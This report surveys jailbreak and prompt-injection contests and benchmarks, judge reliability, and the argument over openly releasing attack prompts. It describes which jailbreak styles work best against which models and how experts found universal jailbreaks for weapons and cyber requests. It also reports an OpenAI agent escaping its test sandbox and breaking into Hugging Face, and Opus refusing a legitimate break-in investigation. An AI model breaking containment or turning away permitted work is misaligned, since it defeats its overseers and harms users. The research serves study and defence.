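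Contests like these increasingly depend on a few experts. The best player on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up an attack on an agent takes much more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical prompts that each worked in several scenarios. For four of the families, a single player had written every prompt, so the models might have looked noticeably safer if those four people hadn't taken part.

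### People compared with automated attacks

The most direct comparison of manual and scripted attacks comes from Crucible, a free site run by the security company Dreadnode, where players can type prompts into a chat window or send them with a script. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Players who used a script for at least part of a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those who did everything by hand. Scripts did best on challenges that required working through many variations. On some challenges that called for a creative idea, people who succeeded by hand did so about five times faster than those who used scripts.

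This evidence for automation is weaker than it looks. Players chose their own method, and those who can write a script probably already know more about security. Mulla and colleagues also sorted the sessions in a way that favours scripts. They first labelled sessions of more than 1,000 prompts as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual, so anyone who tried a few prompts and gave up was likely to count as a manual failure. A script can also send prompts that a person wrote, so the study can't show whether people or programs write better ones.

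Comparing humans and automated methods by success rate per attempt is no fairer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that an open contest attracts many beginners, who lower the human average. Automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts, so they can find more weaknesses in less time despite a low success rate.

Human prompts seem to expose some problems that an automatic search might miss. Toyer and colleagues found players' prompts easier to interpret than computed attack strings, which often look like gibberish, and noticed that players used knowledge from outside the game. Some players exploited a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled badly, which someone had already described online. Others found text that caused errors in OpenAI's systems and cut the model's response short, a fault that may have had nothing to do with the model itself. These observations come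 from reading the prompts, since the game did not compare people with an automatic attacker.

The main attraction of automation is scale. Bazinska and colleagues crowdsourced their attacks because they considered the automated ones available in 2025 too weak for their scenarios, but they found crowdsourcing expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) introduced a model trained to attack other models, arguing that existing ways of finding weaknesses could not keep up.

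### What the organisers published

| Contest | What the public gets | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust, 2023 | Attacks and defences, with the model's responses, times and player numbers | Entries that broke the site's terms left out |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | More than 600,000 prompts | None for AI companies' benefit, such as a period of early access |
| Gandalf, 2024 study | About 279,000 prompts | Licence forbids attacking a system without its owner's consent |
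| Gandalf: Agent Breaker, 2025 | Test code and the weaker attacks | Strongest attacks withheld |
| Gray Swan agent contest, 2025 | Results and a few examples, with a promise to release test cases | Private leaderboard planned, to prevent misuse and training to the test |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, first round | Test environment and 95 attacks | Other attacks shared with AI developers and government institutes |

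The teams behind the two prompt collections from 2023 released them almost in full, reasoning that anyone who wanted a working jailbreak could already find one online. Toyer and colleagues added that jailbreak websites were more up to date than their own data. HackAPrompt's organisers launched a second edition with Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 2.0* (2025), and now offer a second public dataset of about 16,900 rows, last updated in July 2025.

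Organisers became more careful once the prompts worked against agents built on current commercial models. Bazinska and colleagues contacted the affected model providers before releasing anything and withheld the 210 attacks that make up their benchmark. On a scale of attack strength from 0 to 1, the withheld attacks average 0.56 across the models and the public ones 0.18, so a company that tests its agent with the public set is using much weaker attacks.

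Dziemian and colleagues published only attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, and on none of the closed models. They had good reason to think these attacks would be of little use against the best-defended systems. When they reran a selection of successful attacks on every model, none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Those that had worked on Opus succeeded on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the UK and US government institutes received all the attacks. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full benchmark without seeing the prompts.

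## What the tests show about model robustness

The success rate in a contest depends on who takes part as well as on the model. A benchmark sends the same prompts to every model, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't test models against the ingenuity of a good player. The large benchmarks of 2026 all found big differences between models, but they give no stable ranking of attack types. Within hours, expert attackers broke some models that withstood every prompt in one benchmark.

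### The MLCommons benchmark

Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, choosing the most downloaded ones that met their criteria. Three were in the smaller class, with up to 31 billion parameters: Gemma 3N E4B from Google, LFM2-24B-A2B from Liquid AI and Qwen 2.5 7B from Alibaba. The five in the larger class were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

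The 264 seed prompts are requests that most models refuse and a few don't, rather than a random sample of harmful requests. The team ran about 12,000 public prompts on twelve models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely. For each of the eleven kinds of harm, they took the 75 remaining prompts that the most models had handled safely, and two reviewers picked 24 that were short, clear and easy to rewrite. The attacks all came from earlier work. For each attack, the team tried various settings on three models and kept the settings that succeeded most often. They ran twelve attacks but reported results for eleven, because the judge could not assess one properly.

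The judge is a group of language models that scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives information that would help someone do it. A response that scores 2 on either scale counts as unsafe, but only the enablement score is used for privacy and sexual content.

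The main result is the Resilience Gap, the share of safe responses to plain seeds minus the share under attack. Across all eight models, 88.92% of responses to the plain seeds were safe, compared with 81.35% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

Almost all of that gap comes from the small models. The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five large ones must have averaged roughly zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain seeds. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, which could be chance, since there were only 264 plain responses per model. Maple and colleagues call the difference between small and large models preliminary because they tested only three small ones. The gap for one of those, Qwen 2.5 7B, may be too large, because it was among the models the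 team used to choose the attack settings and was also used to help write the prompts for one attack.

The results also differ by kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Resilience Gap (points) | Unsafe, plain seeds (%) | Unsafe, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
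| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

The models were best at refusing plain requests about violent crimes and weapons, and attacks made the most difference in these two areas. Under attack, the rate of unsafe responses was between about 15% and 23% for all eleven kinds of harm. A model's record on plain requests for help with weapons is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a jailbreak. The exact sizes of the gaps are less certain because each rate for plain requests is based on 192 responses (24 seeds and eight models). The 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe responses.

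Two categories of attack worked much better than the rest. Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and prompts that ask for the answer in a structured format 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the wording or characters all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%, slightly above the 11.08% for plain seed prompts.

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps. The model may misinterpret the rewritten request and so give a harmless answer by accident. The judge may fail to decode a harmful answer that the model has written in code. Or the model may detect the jailbreak and refuse. Such refusals aren't entirely good news, because a model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak will also refuse harmless prompts of the same form. The benchmark's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

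### When the rewritten prompt confuses the model

Hong and colleagues have better evidence on the first explanation, because they tracked each request individually. They compared six models accessed over the internet, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, with five small models they ran themselves. Each model received the same 100 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten by 16 attacks. After rewriting, some requests that a model had refused got a harmful answer, and some that it had answered no longer did.

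| Share of requests | Six remote models | Five small local models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer to the plain request | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Became harmful under attack | +20.4% | +21.2% |
| Stopped being harmful under attack | −4.2% | −20.3% |
| Harmful answer under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

(The second column is out by 0.1 because of rounding.)

The attacks got past refusals about equally often in the remote and small models. But the small models also stopped giving many of the harmful answers they had given to plain requests, often because they couldn't follow a request that an attack had turned into code, reversed or drawn in text characters. The Resilience Gap combines the two effects into one number, which would be about 16 points for the remote models and less than 1 for the small ones. This would make the small models look far more robust. In the most extreme case, Ministral-8B gave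 harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but to an average of 24.8% of the rewritten ones, mainly because it couldn't follow them.

Failure to decode disguised requests probably isn't the main reason for the negative gaps in the MLCommons benchmark, because those gaps occurred in large models, which should be better at decoding, while small models had large positive gaps. It seems more likely that the large models recognized the jailbreak or that the judge made errors, although the two studies used different attacks and nobody has tested this directly.

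A model with a low average can also be vulnerable to a particular attack. GPT-5.2 gave no harmful answers to the plain requests, and attacks on it succeeded 4.7% of the time on average, but one automated search method succeeded 41.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 11.0%, but an attack that disguises requests as encrypted code reached 68% on it and 94% on GPT-4.1. An attacker who knows which attack works best on a model has no reason to use the others, so each model's worst result matters more than its average.

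Hong and colleagues could not produce a stable ranking of attack types, because leaving out a single method could reverse the order. On the remote models, attacks that disguise the wording of a request seemed to lead by 2.3 points, but without the encrypted-code attack they trailed by 1.7. On the local models, attacks that use a second language model to write or improve prompts led by 3.9 points, but they trailed by 2.0 once the team left out one method. Role-play attacks did well in the MLCommons results, but those results come from only eleven attacks, so the finding may not hold for a different selection.

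An attack's success also depends on the second model, the assistant that writes the prompts. Hong and colleagues ran one attack on Qwen3-8B with four different assistants. It succeeded 27% of the time when Qwen3-8B wrote the prompts for itself and 61% of the time with Vicuna-13B, an older model with little training to refuse. PandaGuard ranks attacks on many more models, but Hong and colleagues found no explicit rule in it requiring all attacks to use the same assistant. An attack could therefore rank high partly because it had a good assistant.

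Hong and colleagues also tested nine defences, and the most effective ones often made the models much less useful, so a low attack success rate is hard to interpret without a test of ordinary usefulness. A simple filter that blocks answers containing listed phrases cut harmful answers from the remote models from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also lowered their accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by 60.6 points, from 89.2%. A gentler defence, which scrambles the prompt slightly and compares the results, reduced accuracy by only 2.8 points but left harmful answers at 22.8%. The best compromise was a method that sorts requests by intent and risk, which the team could run only on the local models. It cut their harmful answers from 37.9% to 6.9% and lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, though it also made the models roughly 10 to 12 points worse at following detailed instructions.

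### Jailbreaks for the most severe harms

The MLCommons benchmark counts a defamatory article and help with a chemical weapon as one unsafe response each. FAR.AI, a non-profit that also tests unreleased models for many developers, looked only at five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. In June and July 2026, it tested hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI and counted universal jailbreaks, defined as prompts that worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

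The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as personas, encodings, false claims of authority and follow-up questions. Most came from public papers, code and forums, but the team usually rewrote them because developers tend to block prompts that have already circulated in the same wording. The blocks can form more than 100 million attacks. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. The full test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each area. To save money, the team tried every attack on a few requests first and used the full set only for those that did well.

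| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least about $14,000 for the two models for which none was found. This is a statistical lower limit that assumes the attacker uses the same random search. Even if 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which would mean many working attacks among 100 million combinations.

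The expert's attacks worked far more often than the random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. But both sets exposed the same weak points. Across the ten combinations of these two weaker models and the five areas, success rates ranked in almost the same order for expert and random attacks (a correlation of 0.93). The expert mostly made known weaknesses easier to exploit. Developers can therefore reasonably use random search, which takes few resources, to find where a model with weak safeguards needs work.

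A new version of a model isn't always more robust in every area. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, also report tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Gleave co-authored the leaderboard and the numbers match, so this is almost certainly the same study rather than independent confirmation. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had separately found a universal jailbreak and reported it to xAI (now SpaceXAI). The jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

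### Expert attackers and the strongest models

Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, whose prompts don't change in response to what the target model does. They left out adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses or internal workings to improve the prompt, because running them for every combination would have required too many resources. They acknowledge that fixed attacks tend to stall against the most robust models, where adaptive attacks can do better.

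OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes several rounds of testing in which the UK AI Security Institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved its safeguards, and the institute tried again. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A few days later, Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 fixed attacks on the same model and found no jailbreaks.

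Tests of GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute developed one in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem.

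When testing GPT-5.6, these experts had access that criminals would not have. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the labels that the filters gave each message. A few hours of testing with this access may equal days or weeks without it, and no published test shows how long an outsider would need. The experts did find weaknesses in the safeguards that the fixed attacks had missed.

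OpenAI also used the equivalent of 700,000 hours of computing time on an A100 graphics chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved normally. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI added further protections. OpenAI had already seen this attack and worked to stop it, so the 0% can't be used to estimate how often a new one would succeed.

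The 83.0% result also matters because a successful jailbreak would be less dangerous than it looks if disguising a request made the model much less competent. The institute's jailbreaks, too, seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports the same finding from tests with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. These attackers presumably selected prompts that leave the model useful, whereas the confusion that Hong and colleagues saw in small models came from published attacks used without modification.

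Success rates are not much use for comparing models when experts eventually break all of them, so some testers measure how long each model takes to break. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that his team had broken every system it tested, but the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. Davies concluded that the improvement came from work on safeguards rather than from more intelligent models, which fits the large differences that FAR.AI later found between leading developers.

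### Judges make different kinds of mistakes

The judges in these benchmarks tend to make opposite mistakes. Maple and colleagues checked theirs against human labels and found that it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. They had tuned it to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, which leads to more false alarms. Timm and colleagues counted a response as harmful only if it passed three checks, for compliance, relevance and specific harmful content. Compared with human labels for 600 responses, their judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses but missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks.

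Suppose a model gives harmful responses 20% of the time. With the first set of error rates, the judge would label about 47% of its responses harmful (0.836 × 20% + 0.379 × 80%). With the second, it would label about 17% harmful (0.764 × 20% + 0.023 × 80%). The same model would look almost three times as unsafe in the first test as in the second.

However, readers can't use the published error rates to correct the MLCommons results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would report an unsafe rate of 37.9% even for a perfectly safe model. The benchmark reported only 18.65% under attack, so the judge must have had a much lower false-alarm rate in the real test than in the check, perhaps because the real test contained more plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The check used 859 responses from just 15 seeds. Nine people labelled the first 40, with high agreement on the final verdict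 (0.88), but only one person labelled each of the rest. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise figures. They consider the judge stable enough to rank models, though they accept that its errors may vary between models, which would also affect the ranking.

FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low because its judge misses some successful attacks. In biology it missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in the check, so an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The judge can't have had this high a miss rate for every attack, since ten passed the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3. But the count of zero in biology on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

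The disagreement is partly about what should count as a successful attack. Souly, Lu and colleagues, who built the StrongREJECT benchmark in 2024, objected to yes-or-no scoring because it can exaggerate how well an attack works. As Maple and colleagues summarise the argument, a response that isn't a refusal may still contain little useful harmful information. StrongREJECT therefore also scores how specific and convincing the response is. The same objection applies to part of the MLCommons scoring, where an enthusiastic but useless answer can get a 2 for legitimization and count as unsafe. Counting such answers may be right for hate or defamation, where the text itself does the harm, but it overstates the danger for weapons.

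The same judge can give very different results on the same responses when the harmful behaviour is described differently. Hong and colleagues ran the HarmBench classifier, which compares a response with a description of the harmful behaviour, on the saved responses from the test with four assistants. With the full adversarial prompt as the description, the classifier marked 83% to 94% of the responses as harmful, depending on the assistant. With the original plain request, it marked 3% to 18%. Their main judge, which is given only the response, marked 27% to 61%. No human labels exist for these responses, so it isn't clear which set of results is closest to the truth.

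Whether a defence appears to work can also depend on which judge scores the answers. Hong and colleagues tested a defence that adds optimised safety text to each prompt. The measured rate of harmful answers rose by 3.2 points with their main judge, did not clearly change with the HarmBench classifier, and fell by 2.0 points with a simple check for refusal phrases.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 judge every response on a scale from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The same three models were also the targets. All three judges agreed on each of the four successful jailbreaks. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was firm or soft, which wouldn't change a yes-or-no result. In several rounds, though, one judge alone would have given a different verdict from the panel, which Owiredu-Ashley takes as a reason not to rely on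 a single judge. That is sensible, but without human labels the study can't show that the panel was right and the dissenting judge wrong. With only 15 conversations, it also can't show whether models are more lenient when they judge their own responses.

### Seeds, attempts and failed attackers

The choice of seed prompts can affect the results as much as the choice of judge. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), plain requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons succeeded 33.8% of the time, and a nested role-play attack succeeded 86.0% of the time. In the MLCommons benchmark, plain requests about indiscriminate weapons succeeded 3.65% of the time. Timm and colleagues, who removed questions with an ordinary scientific use, found that the models they tested refused almost every plain request. The three studies used different models and judges, but much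 of the difference probably comes from how many requests have an innocent reading. Hong and colleagues chose 50 requests that models often answer and 50 that they usually refuse, so their average would change with a different mix.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can make several attempts. The MLCommons rate of 18.65% is an average over individual attacks, while a real attacker can try all eleven. If the attacks succeeded independently at that rate, at least one would work on about 90% of requests (1 − 0.8135¹¹). The true figure is surely lower, because when one attack fails on a request, the others are more likely to fail too. But Hong and colleagues saw a large effect in practice when they ran their attack with four assistants. It succeeded on at most 61% of requests with any single assistant, and on 88% with at least one of the four.

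Some attempts fail before the target model receives a prompt. Owiredu-Ashley found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so he trained a separate attacker to refuse less. The new attacker still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In early runs, it also stopped pursuing its goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the target for its insights. A test that counts these as failed attacks makes the target look safer than it is. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in two of five conversations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one. But the experiment ran only one conversation per model and goal and lost some turns to attacker failures, so the results are not reliable evidence of which model is safer.

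Even two versions of the same benchmark may not be comparable. The Resilience Gap was 19.8 points in MLCommons version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress, because they had changed the models, seeds, attacks and judge. The three small models in the new version have a gap of about 21 points, close to the old average.

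## The case for open release

Different arguments for open release justify releasing different material. Anyone checking a published result needs the exact prompts, while a company testing its own chatbot needs a program that can write new ones.

### Results that other people can check

Chouldechova and colleagues could show how much repetition raises success rates because they could resend another study's seed prompts. Seeds are plain requests, so sharing them carries little risk. To check a claim about a particular jailbreak, other researchers also need the rewritten text, which many teams have not shared. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) name withheld prompts as one reason other researchers can't reproduce many published results, along with closed code and commercial models that keep changing. Hobbyist websites were no substitute for a proper archive, because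 some had already gone offline.

A submission to JailbreakBench consists of the jailbreak prompts and details such as the number of queries the attack needed. The organisers reserve the right to check entries by hand and flag those where the judge has counted many harmless answers as successes, which they couldn't do if entrants submitted only a success rate. When the organisers ran one well-known automated attack themselves, it succeeded on only 3% of requests to a Llama 2 model, and its results were generally somewhat lower than earlier papers had reported. They think the main causes were harder requests and a stricter judge. Anyone can check this explanation by running another judge on the same responses.

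Fixed prompts also allow a fair comparison of defences. On GPT-4, one set of prompts succeeded 78% of the time with no defence, 56% against a defence that scrambles a few characters in several copies of the prompt, and 10% against one that erases parts of the prompt and checks what is left. Chao and colleagues warn that reused prompts give only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, since someone who knew about the defence would tailor the attack to it.

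Researchers who build AI hacking tools have also debated whether to release them. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, quote the team behind CyBench, a set of hacking tasks for language models, on why it released its code. The team concedes that open code can't guarantee reproducible results, but argues that keeping code secret can make them impossible to reproduce.

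The hardest argument for openness to answer is that independent researchers need the prompts to check reported success rates, which depend heavily on the judge and the number of attempts. But this only requires giving those researchers access to the prompts, not releasing them to everyone.

### What attackers already have

Chao and colleagues also argue that publication helps attackers very little. The code for most jailbreaking attacks was already public when they wrote, so a malicious user could produce new prompts without their archive. Most of the information the prompts extract was also available through search engines, because models learn from the web.

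*Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) compares a popular role-play jailbreak with the tactics of coercive control in abusive relationships. Ackles and Whitson worried that publishing the paper might make such jailbreaks more common or more effective, but decided that it probably wouldn't. They reasoned that jailbreaks already circulate freely among hobbyists, while few people outside those communities study them, so security researchers had more to learn from the paper than attackers did. They also concluded that they couldn't make their argument without reproducing the jailbreak's text.

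Lempinen and colleagues, who developed AVISE, argue that if researchers stopped publishing red-teaming tools, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. They released AVISE's code and the report files from their own tests. However, they ask people who find a weakness with it to practise coordinated disclosure by telling the vendor well before publishing.

The point about search engines is weaker now than it was in 2024, when Chao and colleagues made it. They were writing about 100 requests, such as one for a phishing email, and the strongest model they tested was GPT-4. Some jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 worked on long hacking tasks, which a search engine can't do for an attacker. The claim that attack code is already public holds up better, but it doesn't establish how many would-be attackers can find the code, run it and get it to work on a current model.

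### Defenders outside the large laboratories

Most universities and small companies can't pay people to attack AI models, as large developers can, so they depend on what others publish. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for an early and unusually well-documented release. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attacks that 324 crowdworkers in the United States had written between November 2021 and June 2022.

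Each worker held a short conversation with an AI assistant and tried to make it say harmful things. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The assistants ran on models of three sizes, some with safety training and some without. Anthropic released the full conversations with the ratings and an automatic harmfulness score.

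Ganguli and colleagues set out the arguments for and against releasing the data in an appendix. The crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold, so few others could afford to repeat the exercise. Researchers could use the data to build filters, automate red teaming and study what successful attacks look like. An earlier dataset of about 5,000 conversations had already proved widely useful. Anthropic also wanted to encourage other organisations to share their findings, since most have strong reasons not to, including that the results can be embarrassing.

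One argument against release was that the same conversations could be used to train a more harmful model. This was a current concern because in June 2022 an independent researcher had trained a model on posts from an offensive internet forum and put it online. The data might also reveal weaknesses in deployed systems, upset readers or expose personal details, although Anthropic removed every conversation that an automatic search for such details had flagged. Bad press was another listed risk, since people might pick out the nastiest examples. Ganguli and colleagues consulted academics and representatives of three other companies, who generally favoured release. The researchers still felt that they had decided "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum for such questions.

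Anthropic's decision is only a limited precedent for publishing jailbreaks of current models. Discrimination, hate speech and incitement to violence were the most common subjects in the part of the data that reviewers labelled. Nobody asked for malicious code. Some workers asked for bomb-making instructions, but Anthropic doubted that they had the expertise to judge the answers. The models were also far less capable than today's, so attackers gained much less from a successful attack. The cost argument still applies, and has probably become stronger now that attacks on AI agents take specialist skills.

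A more recent case shows why some defenders don't want to depend on a large company's permission. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that was taking a hacking test escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first turned to Anthropic's model Opus to investigate the break-in, but Opus refused because of its safeguards against hacking. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model instead. The incident concerned access to models, not prompts, but any permission system for prompts could also turn away legitimate users.

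### Pliny the Liberator and the pressure of publicity

Some jailbreakers publish to put pressure on developers. In the years before July 2026, the best known of them was the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, also called Pliny the Prompter, who posted working jailbreaks on principle. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. Pliny posted a jailbreak for it at 2:29 that afternoon, as VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024) recounts.

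In the interview, Pliny called public red teaming and the disclosure of jailbreaks "a public service" that did part of the companies' job for them. Pliny saw this work, done responsibly, as the best chance of finding and patching harmful weaknesses before they got out of hand, and also hoped to show people what the models could really do and how little the filters achieved. Pliny said jailbreaks also had good uses, such as comedy and medical or financial analysis, and thought removing the restrictions might even make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely.

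By the end of 2025, Pliny was leading BT6, a group of 28 hackers who refused work if they couldn't publish the data. The notes to a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), report that Pliny declined to take part in a $30,000 Anthropic bounty for breaking its safeguards. Pliny complained of software bugs, faulty judging and shifting goals, and wanted the contest data to be open. The notes call guardrails "security theater" because open models are close behind closed ones anyway. In this view, real security comes from protecting the whole system around a model.

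Two of these claims are hard to reconcile, because if safeguards are theatre, publishing jailbreaks can't do much to improve them. Pliny told VentureBeat that, as far as they knew, no developer had fully patched one of their jailbreaks, because a few retries or a couple of changed words would make it work again. Yet the same article reports that OpenAI patched the GPT-4o prompt. Both may be true, since developers can block one wording and miss close variants, as Shen and colleagues found with ChatGPT in 2023.

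Chao and colleagues offer another hint that developers respond to publicized jailbreaks. The most popular template on the JailbreakChat website worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an open-weight model with little safety training, but never on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think OpenAI had probably patched it because it was so popular. However, it also never worked on Meta's Llama 2, so ordinary safety training might explain the failures just as well.

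A more modest benefit of publicity is that a developer cannot play down a weakness, as it could after a private report, once thousands of people have tried the prompt for themselves.

### The precedent from software security

Security researchers argued over whether to publish software flaws long before chatbots. In the early 2000s, vendors often responded to private reports of a flaw by delaying any announcement or even threatening to sue. Some researchers responded with full disclosure, publishing the flaw without telling the vendor first. The alternative was to warn the vendor and wait for a fix, which supporters called responsible disclosure. Happe and Cito note that the industry now prefers "coordinated disclosure", because the old name implied that everyone else was irresponsible.

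Many researchers now warn the vendor but set a deadline, so that it can't delay forever. Since 2021, Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, has given vendors 90 days to release a fix, with 14 more on request. Once the fix is out, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws found by others to vendors, allows 120 days. These policies keep the central idea of full disclosure, that vendors act faster when they can't control the publication date.

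The security industry commonly publishes programs that carry out a whole type of attack, such as sqlmap, which tests websites for SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form). Code that exploits one specific flaw more often goes through coordinated disclosure. Sellers are also more careful with software for secretly controlling computers after a break-in. Cobalt Strike's makers, for example, often check a buyer's background, although free alternatives are available to anyone.

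Happe and Cito put AI hacking tools and their prompts in the same class as sqlmap and conclude that researchers can release them. Of the 15 prototypes they surveyed that used language models to break into computers, ten came with public code or other materials. The most common justification, given for nine, was that defenders need to prepare. One group refused to release its code. Like supporters of release, it appealed to the field's tradition, which it said was to describe a method without releasing the specific code.

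Supporters of openness also point to an earlier attempt by governments to restrict such software. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that covers conventional weapons, added "intrusion software" to its control list. Researchers, large vendors and companies that run reward programs for reporting flaws protested that the rule would hinder routine work, such as sharing a flaw with a colleague abroad. Happe and colleagues recount that the United States declined to adopt the rule as written and that the members later narrowed it. Such restrictions burden law-abiding people more than criminals, who can buy equivalent tools on the black market.

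This history explains why so many security researchers distrust secrecy, but it is weaker evidence that openness made software safer. Neither paper measures how much sooner vendors fix a flaw under threat of publication, or how many extra attacks follow when the details are published. Happe and Cito also knew of no academic research on the ethics of open-source tools for breaking into systems, even though the industry had been releasing them for years.

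### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

The main objection to this precedent is that a model's weaknesses, unlike software flaws, often can't be fixed. Mozilla made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026. Once users install such a fix, published code that exploits the flaw stops working. A jailbreak that gets a model to play a character doesn't rely on a faulty line of code that a developer could correct. Even after OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks reported in GPT-5.6, the testers expected to find similar ones. On an open-weight model, a published jailbreak can keep working for as long as anyone has a copy of the model.

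Supporters of openness can reply that this is a poor argument for secrecy. Researchers delay publication to give the vendor time to fix the flaw. If no fix is coming, the delay has no natural end, and companies meanwhile keep connecting models to email accounts and payment systems without knowing how easily the models fail. These companies need to limit the damage that a compromised model can do. Happe and Cito made a similar argument about autonomous hacking agents, saying that the greater danger called for precautions such as human approval rather than secrecy.

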